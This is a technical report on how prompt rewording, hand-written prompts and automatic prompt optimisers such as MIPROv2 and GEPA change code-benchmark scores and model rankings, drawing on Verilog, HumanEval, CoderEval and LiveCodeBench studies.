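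In the defect detection examples that Pan and colleagues give, models scored between 42% and 58% on a question with two possible answers, which is close to what guessing would score if both answers were equally common. If no model can do a task, there is no real ranking for different templates to reproduce. The low W on this task is a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but it is little evidence of how rewording affects models that can do the work.

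Pan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They used ten templates per task, chosen partly because those templates had changed the open models' scores the most. Outside the two Java tasks, no template beat the original by more than about 4%. W was below 0.85 on five of the eight tasks, but with only three models, one pair repeatedly swapping places is enough to lower it that far.

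### Templates that suit one model, and the effect of temperature

Pan and colleagues listed each model's ten best templates and found that two models shared only about one or two on average. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 100 templates would share one on average. They conclude that good templates don't transfer between models, though part of the explanation may be that many templates differ so little in quality that chance decides which ones reach the top ten. In either case, a template that did well for one model is hardly more likely than any other to be among the best for the next, so an evaluator can't count on finding one that is best for every model.

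Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the effect of the template. On output prediction, Pan and colleagues ran every template five times at each of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, then used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of temperature and template on the score. Temperature mattered more than the template for all ten models. Its F value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was between 3,238 and 26,664, while the template's was between 56 and 6,888. The F value for the interaction between the two was at most 60, so a template that helped a model at one temperature mostly helped it at the others too. Because the analysis treats each model separately, it doesn't show whether temperature changes their order.

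### Whether rigid scoring explains the differences

Hua and colleagues blamed rigid scoring for much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts, because rankings became more consistent when a language model judged the answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a model's answers on a cybersecurity test scored 0.3% when they had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin with it.

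Unit tests avoid most of this problem. The closest comparison in Hua and colleagues' experiments is MATH, a set of competition problems on which a program checks whether an answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference. The average rank correlation between templates was 0.96 with either the program or the judge. If unit tests work equally well, code benchmarks should rank models consistently without a judge.

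Pan and colleagues' results largely fit that prediction. With 100 templates, W is almost equal to the average rank correlation, which Hua and colleagues report, so the two sets of numbers are comparable. Without a judge, W was already between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven of the eight code tasks. The exception, defect detection, is the task that scores the model's choice of answer instead of running code. Replies were limited to 30 tokens, so a model that started with an explanation might never have reached its answer. Rigid scoring and guessing could both have contributed to the low agreement on that task.

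Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers even when the ranking of models stays the same. Human graders checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under 12 templates. On 32% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Such changes leave a ranking intact if the gains and losses roughly cancel out, or if they affect all the models about equally.

### Errors before the tests run

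Unit tests check only the program that the extraction software takes from a model's reply. Pan and colleagues read samples of the extracted answers, fixed a few cases that the original benchmark software had mishandled, and rescored everything. They still counted replies with the wrong tags as failures, reasoning that the model had not followed instructions. This rule is defensible, but it means that some of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from tag errors rather than differences in programming performance.

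Such errors can be large. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked for programs inside JSON, a structured data format, and found that pass rates fell to almost zero unless the extractor repaired the line breaks. In the same study, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 59.8% with a plain prompt, the lowest of five models, but averaged about 88% when the prompt asked for JSON or XML, roughly level with the best. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the model's hidden reasoning, but a fault in extracting code from its plain replies would produce the same pattern. One would have to inspect the replies to tell which explanation is right.

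An extractor can also lose part of a correct program. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) describes a HumanEval problem whose prompt supplies a helper function. When a model returned the complete target function, the evaluator sometimes extracted it without the helper. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored other teams' models with its own software and usually came within about two points of the published results. On two code benchmarks its scores were 13 points lower than published, because the original teams had generated or cleaned up the answers differently.

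Some prompts leave out information that a model needs to pass the tests. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, doesn't state the function name that its tests will call. When Fetanat (2026) supplied the names in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, pass@128 for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. If a reworded prompt happened to include the name, the gain would look like the result of better wording, even though the name was the only new information about the problem.

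### Why a judge model is a poor replacement for tests

Hua and colleagues recommend judge models and got almost the same results with two different ones. But a judge that reads code without running it can miss basic errors. Fetanat tested a further-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B that, for unknown reasons, had begun to produce invalid Python in two thirds of its answers. The judge, the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, approved 60.56% of the invalid answers. With 128 attempts per problem, it scored the damaged model and the original almost equally, at 96.4% and 97.2%, while the unit tests gave 28.3% and 44.2%.

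Rewording the judge's prompt can also change the order of models. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote five versions of a judge's instructions that people rated as asking for the same thing, and used each version to rank four models. When the judge scored the correctness of answers to reading-comprehension questions, Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged only 0.18, and a model's position changed in 43.3% of the comparisons. GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus's from first to fourth. But on one of the dialogue tasks, all five versions gave the same order.

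Hua and colleagues changed the judge model but not the wording of its instructions, so they could not have seen this effect. Subasic and colleagues used 100 answers per task, none of them code, and the models may have been close in ability on the task with the most reversals. Their judge also marked that task from one to five, which leaves more room for interpretation than deciding whether an answer matches the reference, as Hua and colleagues' judge did. Subasic and colleagues' result is still a good reason to keep unit tests for code and work on repairing the extractor instead.

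### Changing the problem text

The experiments so far mostly changed the text around each problem. Thureck and colleagues instead changed the layout of the HumanEval problems, putting the same wording into JSON, Markdown and YAML, and ran GPT-4o ten times on each problem. The average pass rates were 0.901, 0.890 and 0.873, against 0.886 for the original layout, and none of the three differed significantly from it. They tested only one model, so there was no ranking to compare, but a range of 2.8 points could reorder models with similar scores if each did best with a different layout.

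Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, had a language model rewrite each HumanEval problem 90 times, as if by programmers with different moods and personalities. They then measured how much the results of 14 open models changed across the rewrites. Stability had no significant correlation with pass@1 and did not improve steadily with model size. Pan and colleagues likewise found no consistent link between a model's average score and its sensitivity. Stability is not always good, because a model that fails a problem under every wording counts as perfectly stable on it.

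The most useful evidence on ranking comes from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, in which Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on HumanEval and on 1,055 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. HumanEval describes each task in a short docstring, whereas a LiveCodeBench problem also states the input format and the limits on each value, and explains its examples, so much of the information appears more than once.

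Akli and colleagues made three edited versions of each problem where possible. One used vaguer words and names, such as "arrange" for "sort". Another contained typing and formatting errors. The third left out a requirement, which changes the task. In one HumanEval problem, for instance, an instruction to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list became an instruction to insert it into the list. Their scores for the ten models also show how many of the 45 pairs of models changed order:

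| Edit | Average change, HumanEval | Pairs reversed | Average change, LiveCodeBench | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 points | 2 | −0.2 points | 0 |
| One requirement removed | −11.8 points | 2 | −0.9 points | 1 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | 3 | −0.4 points | 0 |

Akli and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the fragility of code models because they relied on benchmarks with very short descriptions. The repeated information in LiveCodeBench probably helps models cope with vaguer wording, but six of the ten models scored below 21% on the original problems, so their scores had less room to fall. Low scores can't fully explain the small drops, though, because the two strongest models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, solved about half the problems and lost at most 1.2 points from vaguer wording.

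The average changes are small, but many individual results changed. With vaguer wording, a model solved about 41 LiveCodeBench problems that it had failed before, and failed about 43 that it had solved. Some edits helped by removing a misleading hint. In one problem, the task was to find the shortest trip through all the cities on a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest path. The original text mentioned very large road lengths and included a warning about overflow, and a model subtracted the longest single road instead. After the researchers deleted the limit on road length, the model used the correct formula.

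Typing errors seem to affect how a program is written more than whether it works. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typing errors changed the generated code much more than synonyms did, but it measured the similarity of the programs, not their correctness. In Akli and colleagues' experiment, typing and formatting errors lowered performance on HumanEval by only 1.5 points.

The edits affected some models more than others. Vaguer wording lowered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's HumanEval score by 12.2 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's by only 1.3, but their order didn't change because the Qwen model was already ahead. Every pair that reversed had been within 1.5 points on the original problems, and on HumanEval the gap was a single problem out of 164. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 swapped places on both benchmarks, so one wording would not be enough to choose between them. Both stayed ahead of the other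 eight models under every wording.

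## Comparing vanilla prompts with different styles of hand-written prompt

The experiments so far changed a prompt's wording but kept its meaning. People who write prompts to raise a score usually go further by prescribing the form of the answer, asking for reasoning, adding solved examples, or specifying details that the original task left open. These changes have altered model rankings far more than rewording has, mostly when one of the models was small or had narrow extra training.

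### Eighteen models writing Verilog

Few experiments on code cover vanilla, hand-written and optimised prompts together. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) covers all three, using 18 models and two benchmarks in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Seven models were commercial, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. The other 11 were small open-weight models, four of which had further training on Verilog (two VeriReason models and two VeriThoughts models).

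One of the benchmarks, also called VeriThoughts, uses a formal check to prove that the model's circuit behaves like a reference circuit for every possible input. The other, VerilogEval v2, has 156 tasks and simulates each circuit on a fixed set of inputs, much like unit tests.

Collini and colleagues used five kinds of prompt:

- The benchmark's own prompt.
- A structured prompt, which gives the model the role of an expert Verilog engineer and uses DSPy to set up labelled fields for the specification and the code.
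- The structured prompt with a request for chain-of-thought.
- A two-step prompt, in which the model first rewrites the specification for an imaginary intern and then writes the circuit from its own rewritten version.
- The two-step prompt with chain-of-thought.

They ran each prompt with and without the same three solved examples, which makes ten conditions, and drew 20 programs per task. These are the pass@10 scores of eight of the models on the VeriThoughts benchmark without examples, in per cent:

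| Model | Benchmark's prompt | Structured | Structured, with reasoning | Two-step | Two-step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 94.7 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.9 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.0 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 86.0 | 52.0 | 89.9 | 83.0 | 89.5 |
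| VeriReason-7B | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 48.4 | 89.5 |
| VeriThoughts-7B | 95.6 | 79.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 56.3 |
| VeriThoughts-14B | 95.3 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 62.5 |

The structured prompt with reasoning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 6.5 points and lowered VeriThoughts-14B by 34.7.

The positions and counts below were calculated for this report from Collini and colleagues' results, because their paper does not rank the models under each prompt. On the VeriThoughts benchmark, switching from the benchmark's prompt to the structured prompt with reasoning moved VeriThoughts-14B from seventh place to last and VeriThoughts-7B from joint fifth to seventeenth. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 13.3 points behind VeriThoughts-14B to 27.9 points ahead. Of the 153 pairs of models, 36 changed order, and 22 of those included one of the two VeriThoughts models. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, adjusted for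 ties, is 0.51, or 0.76 without those two models.

Eight of the other 14 reversals were between commercial models. All seven commercial models scored between 94.5% and 97.2% under the benchmark's prompt, so a gain of two or three points was enough to move one past several others. Four more reversals occurred because VeriReason-3B gained almost 15 points and overtook four other open models.

The VeriThoughts models also did badly on VerilogEval when the prompt changed. VeriThoughts-7B led the 11 open models with 66.5% under the benchmark's prompt, but came eighth with 45.9% under the structured prompt with reasoning. Two commercial models changed places by a wider margin than on the first benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 trailed GPT-5 nano by 8.4 points under the benchmark's prompt, but led by one point under the two-step prompt with reasoning.

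All these scores are for ten attempts. With a single attempt, the structured prompt with reasoning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on VeriThoughts by only one point, from 61.5% to 62.5%. Solved examples could change pass@1 much more. With the benchmark's prompt, Qwen2.5-3B scored 62.9% and the much larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 57.9%. When the three examples were added, the 3B model fell to 7.0% and the 14B model rose to 69.1%. Collini and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with the longer text and the examples' particular conventions. The 3B model scored 51.4% when the prompt combined the examples with the structured layout, so much of the loss may have come from the format of its replies.

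### Why the same prompt helped some models and hurt others

Collini and colleagues attribute the VeriThoughts models' losses to their extra training, which used examples in one rigid format and so weakened the models' ability to follow other instructions. The VeriReason models, whose training included feedback from simulated circuits, handled the structured prompt better. The VeriThoughts models could still write Verilog, however. Under the structured prompt with reasoning, VeriThoughts-14B solved 17.9% of the tasks in one attempt but 60.6% in ten. Collini and colleagues did not classify the failed replies, and some of them may have contained a correct circuit in the wrong place.

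The two-step prompt has a different weakness, which Collini and colleagues call specification drift. The model works from its own rewritten specification, so any detail it changes or invents carries over into the circuit. This may partly explain why VeriReason-7B fell from 86.7% to 48.4%. Rewriting can also help, probably by filling gaps in a vague specification. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 7.6 points from it on VeriThoughts and 10.4 on VerilogEval.

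Drift can't explain everything. VeriReason-7B recovered to 89.5% when the two-step prompt also included a reasoning step, although it was still working from a rewritten specification. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B fell from 86.0% to 52.0% under the structured prompt and rose to 89.9% with reasoning. A model that loses at least a third of its score and recovers completely after one added instruction probably had trouble with the reply format rather than the circuits. Collini and colleagues also think the reasoning step repairs some format errors.

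GPT-5 mini is the clearest case, because Collini and colleagues found out what had gone wrong. With one attempt on VeriThoughts, it ranked first of the 18 models under the benchmark's prompt, at 92.5%. Under the two-step prompt, it scored 51.4% and came eleventh, behind Qwen2.5-3B. It had often added a testbench, extra code that feeds trial inputs to a circuit, and this made the evaluation software fail. When they removed the testbenches, its results were in line with those from the other prompts, so the drop did not reflect how well GPT-5 mini designs circuits.

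Format may also explain some of the gains. Gemini 3 Pro's pass@1 on VeriThoughts rose from 87.0% to 95.5% with the structured prompt, and to 95.6% with only the three examples added to the benchmark's prompt. Either change took it from sixth place to first. The two changes have little in common except that both show the model what a reply should look like.

Instructions can also interfere with one another. Jadhav and colleagues combined output formats such as JSON with personas and expressions of urgency. Some requirements that were harmless or helpful alone caused large drops in performance when combined, and the size of the drop depended on the model. An evaluator who tests each instruction separately could therefore unknowingly assemble a prompt that works well for one model and badly for another.

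### What an optimiser added

Collini and colleagues also tried GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model revises the prompt over many rounds, using feedback on earlier attempts. They started from the structured prompt with reasoning and tuned it separately for Qwen2.5-14B and for GPT-4.1 nano, the cheapest commercial model in the study. They used 125 problems from a third Verilog dataset, 100 for optimising and 25 for validation.

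On both benchmarks, the optimised prompts scored about the same as the prompt they started from. The small differences went in both directions and stayed within the normal variation in the unoptimised prompt's scores. GPT-4.1 nano was more than 25 points ahead of Qwen2.5-14B on VeriThoughts with one attempt, so such small differences could not have changed their order.

The prompt for GPT-4.1 nano was a few lines long and began with the remains of a code block, as if its first part were missing. Another run with a different random seed produced a similarly short prompt and similar scores. The prompt for Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, was long and full of sensible advice about Verilog, such as how to handle two kinds of reset and when to declare a signal as a register. Collini and colleagues then expanded the search to more samples and iterations. The prompts became more detailed and looked better,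 but the scores didn't improve.

Their explanation is that the models had reached a capacity ceiling, because no prompt can supply an understanding of hardware design that a model lacks. This is plausible for tasks that a model never solves, but missing knowledge can't be the main reason that Qwen2.5-14B failed VeriThoughts tasks on a typical first attempt. With the unoptimised prompt, it solved 60.4% of the tasks in one attempt and 94.3% in ten, so it could write a correct circuit for most of the tasks that it first failed. The advice in the optimised prompt did not make its first attempt more likely to be correct.

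### Longer system prompts and solved examples

*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested whether more detailed instructions help. It compared four open-weight models on CoderEval, which has 230 Java and 230 Python problems. The models were OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-OSS-20B and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

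The shortest of their five system prompts told the model that it was a highly skilled code generator and should write a method from the description. Each of the others added one rule to the previous prompt:

1. Follow the given signature and output type strictly.
2. Handle invalid inputs and runtime problems.
3. Think step by step before writing code, but keep the reasoning private.
4. Cover enough edge cases to pass all potential unit tests.

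To compare prompts, they used McNemar's test, which ignores the problems on which two prompts gave the same result and checks whether the rest split evenly. For example, the prompt with three rules raised the largest Qwen model's Java score from 37.4% to 42.6%, a net gain of 12 problems. Together with the reported odds ratio of 4.0, this means the model newly solved 16 problems and newly failed four. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time.

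That was the only significant improvement in 32 comparisons against the shortest prompt, all run at temperature 0 without solved examples. The three significant losses were all in Java for the smallest Qwen model, whose score fell from 32.6% to about 27% under the three longest prompts.

Solved examples changed the picture in Java. Cheng and Mastropaolo added either three fixed examples, the same for every problem, or three retrieved ones, which a program chose from a large collection for their similarity to the problem. These are the pass@1 scores for Java at temperature 0, with the shortest and the longest system prompt:

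| Model | No examples, short / long | Fixed examples, short / long | Retrieved examples, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6 / 40.0 | 14.3 / 29.6 | 26.1 / 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4 / 39.6 | 7.0 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6 / 35.2 | 13.0 / 28.7 | 12.2 / 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6 / 26.5 | 29.6 / 33.0 | 26.1 / 31.3 |

With the short prompt and fixed examples, the smallest model rose from joint last to first, 15 points ahead of the next one, and the 32B model fell from second to last. Anyone who ran only this few-shot prompt would have concluded that the smallest model was the best at Java. The longer system prompts recovered much of the lost performance, and all the improvements for the three larger models were significant, but the smallest model still came first under all five system prompts. With retrieved examples and the long prompt,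 GPT-OSS-20B and the 32B model returned to the top two places.

In Python, fixed examples had almost no effect. With the short system prompt at temperature 0, no model's score moved by more than 1.3 points, and all four models ranked in the same order as without examples.

Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that the larger code models can already write concise, testable Java methods, and that unfiltered examples push them towards other conventions. A formatting problem could also have contributed to the lower scores. They had found that language labels in front of the code could reduce a score to zero, and they removed those labels before running the tests. They do not report what the 32B model's failed replies contained when it was given fixed examples, so it is unclear how much of its fall to 7.0% is due to incorrect programs.

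### Style and information

A hand-written prompt can change how the task is presented, or it can add information about the correct answer. "Handle edge cases" only changes the style, because it doesn't specify the cases or the correct behaviour, whereas "Return False for an empty list" adds information. Added information makes the task easier, so a higher score doesn't mean the same thing as one that comes from a change in style. Fetanat's experiment with function names in MBPP was an extreme case, since code could not pass the tests without them.

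In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) measured how much the amount of information in a prompt matters. For each problem, they had GPT-4.1 write a very detailed prompt from the original text and the reference solution. They then made less detailed versions by summarising it to between 10 and 200 words, or by removing paragraphs or blocks of sentences. The least detailed prompt contained only the function signature and any necessary setup code. This gave 41 prompts per problem for HumanEval and for two parts of ParEval, a scientific programming benchmark. One part uses ordinary C++, and the other uses OpenMP, a system for running parts of a program in parallel.

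Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28.0% of the HumanEval problems from the signature alone, 79.9% with a 50-word description and 86.0% with 100 words. The most detailed prompt also gave 86.0%, and HumanEval's original text gave 86.6%. On ParEval's OpenMP problems, the score rose from 66.7% with the original text to 96.7% with the most detailed prompt. HumanEval's short docstrings thus seem to contain most of what this model needed, while ParEval's descriptions left out a lot of useful detail. The most useful additions were precise descriptions of the input and output, explicit treatment of edge cases, and a breakdown of the solution into steps.

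The last of these gives the model part of the solution. GPT-4.1 had seen the reference solution, so its prompts could describe the algorithm, even though Zi and colleagues checked that they did not contain the full code. The score of 96.7% shows that the model could turn a detailed plan into a parallel program, but not that it could have devised the plan itself.

Zi and colleagues tested eight models from two families and found that within each family the larger models did better at every level of prompt detail. On the original text of the ordinary C++ problems, the 7B Qwen model had been ahead of the 14B one by only one problem out of 60. The detailed prompts slightly favoured the 14B model, because they had edited or regenerated 25 of the prompts until that model could usually solve the problem.

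Cheng and Mastropaolo's last rule also concerned edge cases, but it didn't name any, and without solved examples it brought no significant gain for any model. One of their Java problems, which asked for a method that reads data into a buffer, shows what was missing. The 32B model passed the tests under only one of the five system prompts. The passing program differed from one of the failed ones in only one line, where the failed program reset a variable called `position`. The reference solution uses `pointer`, and another failed program used `readPointer`, so the model was apparently guessing the name.

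The successful prompt differed from the one that produced `position` only in its request for private reasoning, which has nothing to do with variable names. The program assumed that all the data would be available at once, so it passed partly because the tests were lenient. Stating the names of the class's variables would have been a more reliable fix and would have helped any model that had to guess them.

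An evaluator can separate the two kinds of change by asking whether someone who had read only the original task could have written the added text. If writing it required the reference solution or the tests, the text adds information, and every model in the comparison should get it. General knowledge, like the Verilog advice in GEPA's prompt for Qwen2.5-14B, is a borderline case because it contains nothing about a particular task but could help a model that doesn't already know it.

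### Brief changes of emphasis

Stronger general-purpose models may hardly react to a short instruction about what to prioritise. Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, gave 50 problems from real programming contests to Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, and collected 64 programs per model and problem. Their four prompts were the same except for one sentence, which asked for an effective solution, for correctness, for efficiency, or for both correctness and efficiency. These are the average percentages of correctness tests that the programs passed:

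| Model | Neutral | Correctness | Efficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 96.0 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |

No model's average moved by more than 2.3 points, and the order was the same under every prompt. o4-mini-high's worst score was above Gemini's best, so it would have ranked higher whichever of the four prompts each model was given. Gemini scored highest on correctness with the prompt that stressed efficiency, so the small differences did not always match the instruction. Claude Opus 4 responded a little more to the prompts. Its score on separate efficiency tests rose from 33.8% under the neutral prompt to 37.2% when the prompt mentioned efficiency, but it stayed far behind the other two models.

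This is good evidence against large effects from a single sentence, but weak evidence about longer hand-written prompts. Meaden and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts brief and think that more elaborate ones might produce larger differences between the models. They requested no specific output structure and gave no examples, and none of the three models had the kind of narrow training that made the VeriThoughts models fragile.

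Adding one sentence to a prompt can still reorder models with nearly equal results. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) added "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm" to a structured prompt and counted how many programs timed out on 202 LeetCode problems. In Python, the count fell from 25 to 16 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only from 28 to 27 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Go, time-outs fell from 16 to 12 for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 11 for DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek-V3 moved ahead, whereas in JavaScript GPT-4.1 overtook it. Zhang and Kothari generated only one program per problem, and a lead of one program could easily disappear in a second run.

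Repeated runs can show how much of a difference between prompts is stable. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared nine prompt styles on five tasks, with nine runs of each style per task. No style was best on every task, and the best style could differ between the mean and the median. After correction for testing five tasks, prompt style had a significant effect on only two. Many of the differences in the means came from a few unusual runs.

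## Running an automatic prompt optimiser

The prompt an optimiser finds depends on the model, the sample tasks, the budget and the rule for choosing the winning prompt. Two evaluators who use the same optimiser on the same models can therefore get different rankings.

### The problem as a formula

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem for systems with any number of prompts. For one model and one prompt, it reduces to

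$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\bigl[\mu(M(p,x),\,m)\bigr] \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

Here p is the prompt, M the target model, x a problem, and m the data used for scoring, such as unit tests. The function μ scores the reply from 0 to 1, and 𝒯 is the distribution the tasks come from. A rollout is one run of the model on one task, including the scoring. If μ is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise, the quantity to maximise is pass@1 over 𝒯, which includes tasks outside the sample.

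No optimiser can guarantee finding the best prompt, because a prompt can be any text and the optimiser usually has no access to the model's internals to guide changes in wording. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) add in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* that people who tune prompts tend to have few examples and small budgets. With 2,000 rollouts and 100 sample tasks, an optimiser could score only 20 prompts on every task.

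### Training, validation and test tasks

An evaluator should divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets. The optimiser writes prompts using the training tasks, the model's replies and the test results for those replies. It then uses the validation tasks to choose among the prompts. The evaluator runs the chosen prompt on the test tasks, which the optimiser has not used, and reports that score.

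The winning prompt's validation score can't serve as the final result because the prompt won partly by luck. If 20 prompts all had a true score of 60% and their measured scores varied independently, the highest measured score would average about 73% on 50 validation tasks and about 64% on 500.

Real searches show the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared the validation scores of prompts chosen by GEPA with their scores on fresh tasks. On Banking77, which involves classifying bank customers' queries, the validation score was 12.7 points too high with 64 validation tasks and 5.2 points too high with 256. On TREC, which involves classifying questions, it was 4.5 points too high with 64 tasks and accurate with 256. Prompts chosen with 64 tasks gained at least as much on fresh tasks as those chosen with 256, so the small validation set mainly inflated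 the score. In a comparison of models, this error would favour whichever model had more candidate prompts or fewer validation tasks.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 edited prompts, which gained 7.9 points on validation tasks but only 5.2 on test tasks. Twelve of the runs improved the validation score, and three of those lowered the test score. In these runs, the optimiser also learned from the validation tasks, so those tasks partly served as training tasks.

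*TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer during the search and accumulate narrow instructions. Such a prompt can do well on unseen tasks from the original source but fail on harder or slightly different ones, so test tasks from the same source can miss this failure. For code, a prompt might suit HumanEval's short functions but not programming-contest problems.

HumanEval is also too small to divide well, since splitting its 164 problems would leave about 55 in each group. It is better to run the search on another set of Python problems and keep all of HumanEval for the test, much as Collini and colleagues did when they optimised on a third Verilog dataset.

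### Bootstrap few-shot with random search

The simplest of the three methods leaves the instruction alone and looks for good solved examples to put beside it. On a coding task it works like this:

1. Run the model on a randomly chosen training task.
2. If the program passes its tests, save the problem, any reasoning and the program as a solved example.
3. Repeat until there are enough examples to make N sets of K examples each.
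4. Put each set into the prompt, score it on the validation tasks, and return the best set.

"Bootstrap" means that the model supplies its own examples. Aali and colleagues tried 16 sets of up to three examples for each model.

A model can't supply an example for a task it never solves. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o produce the examples for two of their harder tasks, even though they were tuning the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The method also treats any reply with a high enough score as a good example, so a faulty program can get into the prompt if the unit tests are lenient.

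The optimiser's candidates should include the prompt without examples. Fixed examples sharply lowered the largest Qwen model's Java score in Cheng and Mastropaolo's experiment, and a search restricted to prompts with examples might have returned one that scored almost as badly.

### MIPROv2

MIPROv2, a later version of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' MIPRO, searches for instructions and examples together. It first collects sets of solved examples in the same way as random search. A language model, the proposer, then writes several candidate instructions. The optimiser gives the proposer a summary of the dataset, a description of the program that uses the prompt, some solved examples, and earlier instructions with their scores.

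Agrawal and colleagues used the "heavy" setting, which produces 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, or 324 combinations for a single prompt. Scoring each on 300 validation tasks would take 97,200 rollouts, so MIPROv2 scores combinations on small random batches and uses a Bayesian model, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, to choose which to try next. The model separates the better trials from the worse ones and is more likely to pick combinations that resemble the better ones. At regular intervals, the optimiser takes the combination with the highest average so far and scores it on the full validation set. At the end, it returns the best of the fully scored combinations.

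Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the original MIPRO with Llama-3-8B on seven tasks, none of them in programming. These are the test scores for three of the tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Not optimised | Instructions only | Examples only (random search) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two Wikipedia articles) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with special rules for the answer format | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
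| Heart Disease (diagnosis from patient data) | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Examples helped more than instructions on most tasks, but not on the version of HotpotQA with special rules, because a few examples can't show every rule. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues think good examples teach the model how to reason more than how to format an answer. On Heart Disease, though, the starting score of 26.8% was worse than guessing between the two possible answers, so part of the large gain probably came from fixing the format.

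MIPRO's Bayesian model can only choose among the instructions already written. If none of the 18 addresses the reason a language model keeps failing, more trials won't produce one that does.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, writes new instructions throughout the search and bases them on the failures it has just seen:

1. Score the seed prompt (the starting prompt) on every validation task and put it in a pool of candidates.
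2. Pick a candidate and run it on a small batch of training tasks.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the replies, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages, and ask it to write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not risen.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every validation task.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

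The "Pareto" in GEPA's name refers to how step 2 chooses a prompt to revise. GEPA finds the top score on each validation task and keeps every candidate that reaches it on at least one task, except those that another candidate beats or equals on every task. It then picks one at random, giving more weight to candidates that are among the best on more tasks. This helps it avoid getting stuck on one approach, which can happen when an optimiser always revises the current best prompt. Suppose prompt P solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, and prompt Q solves only 3 and 4. P has the better average, but GEPA also keeps Q because only Q solves task 4. It picks P with probability 3/5 and Q with probability 2/5.

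This rule seems to matter. Agrawal and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks and measured an average gain of 12.4 points with the rule, 6.1 when the search always revised the best candidate, and 5.1 when it kept the four best.

GEPA can also merge two candidates when a system uses several prompts, for example one to write a search query and another to write the answer. If two candidates descend from the same ancestor and different prompts were improved in each, the merged version takes both improved prompts. An ordinary coding benchmark uses only one prompt, so there is nothing to merge.

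### One GEPA round on a coding task

The following round is invented. With the seed prompt "Complete this Python function.", the model solves 31 of 50 validation tasks. GEPA draws three training tasks, including `has_close_elements`, and the model solves one of them.

- **Failing tests.** For `has_close_elements`, the program compares only neighbouring numbers and fails the test with the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1. Another program should remove repeated words and ignore capitals, but it treats "The" and "the" as different words.
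- **Diagnosis.** The revising model reads both programs and the test messages. It concludes that the code fits the examples in the docstring but not the full description.
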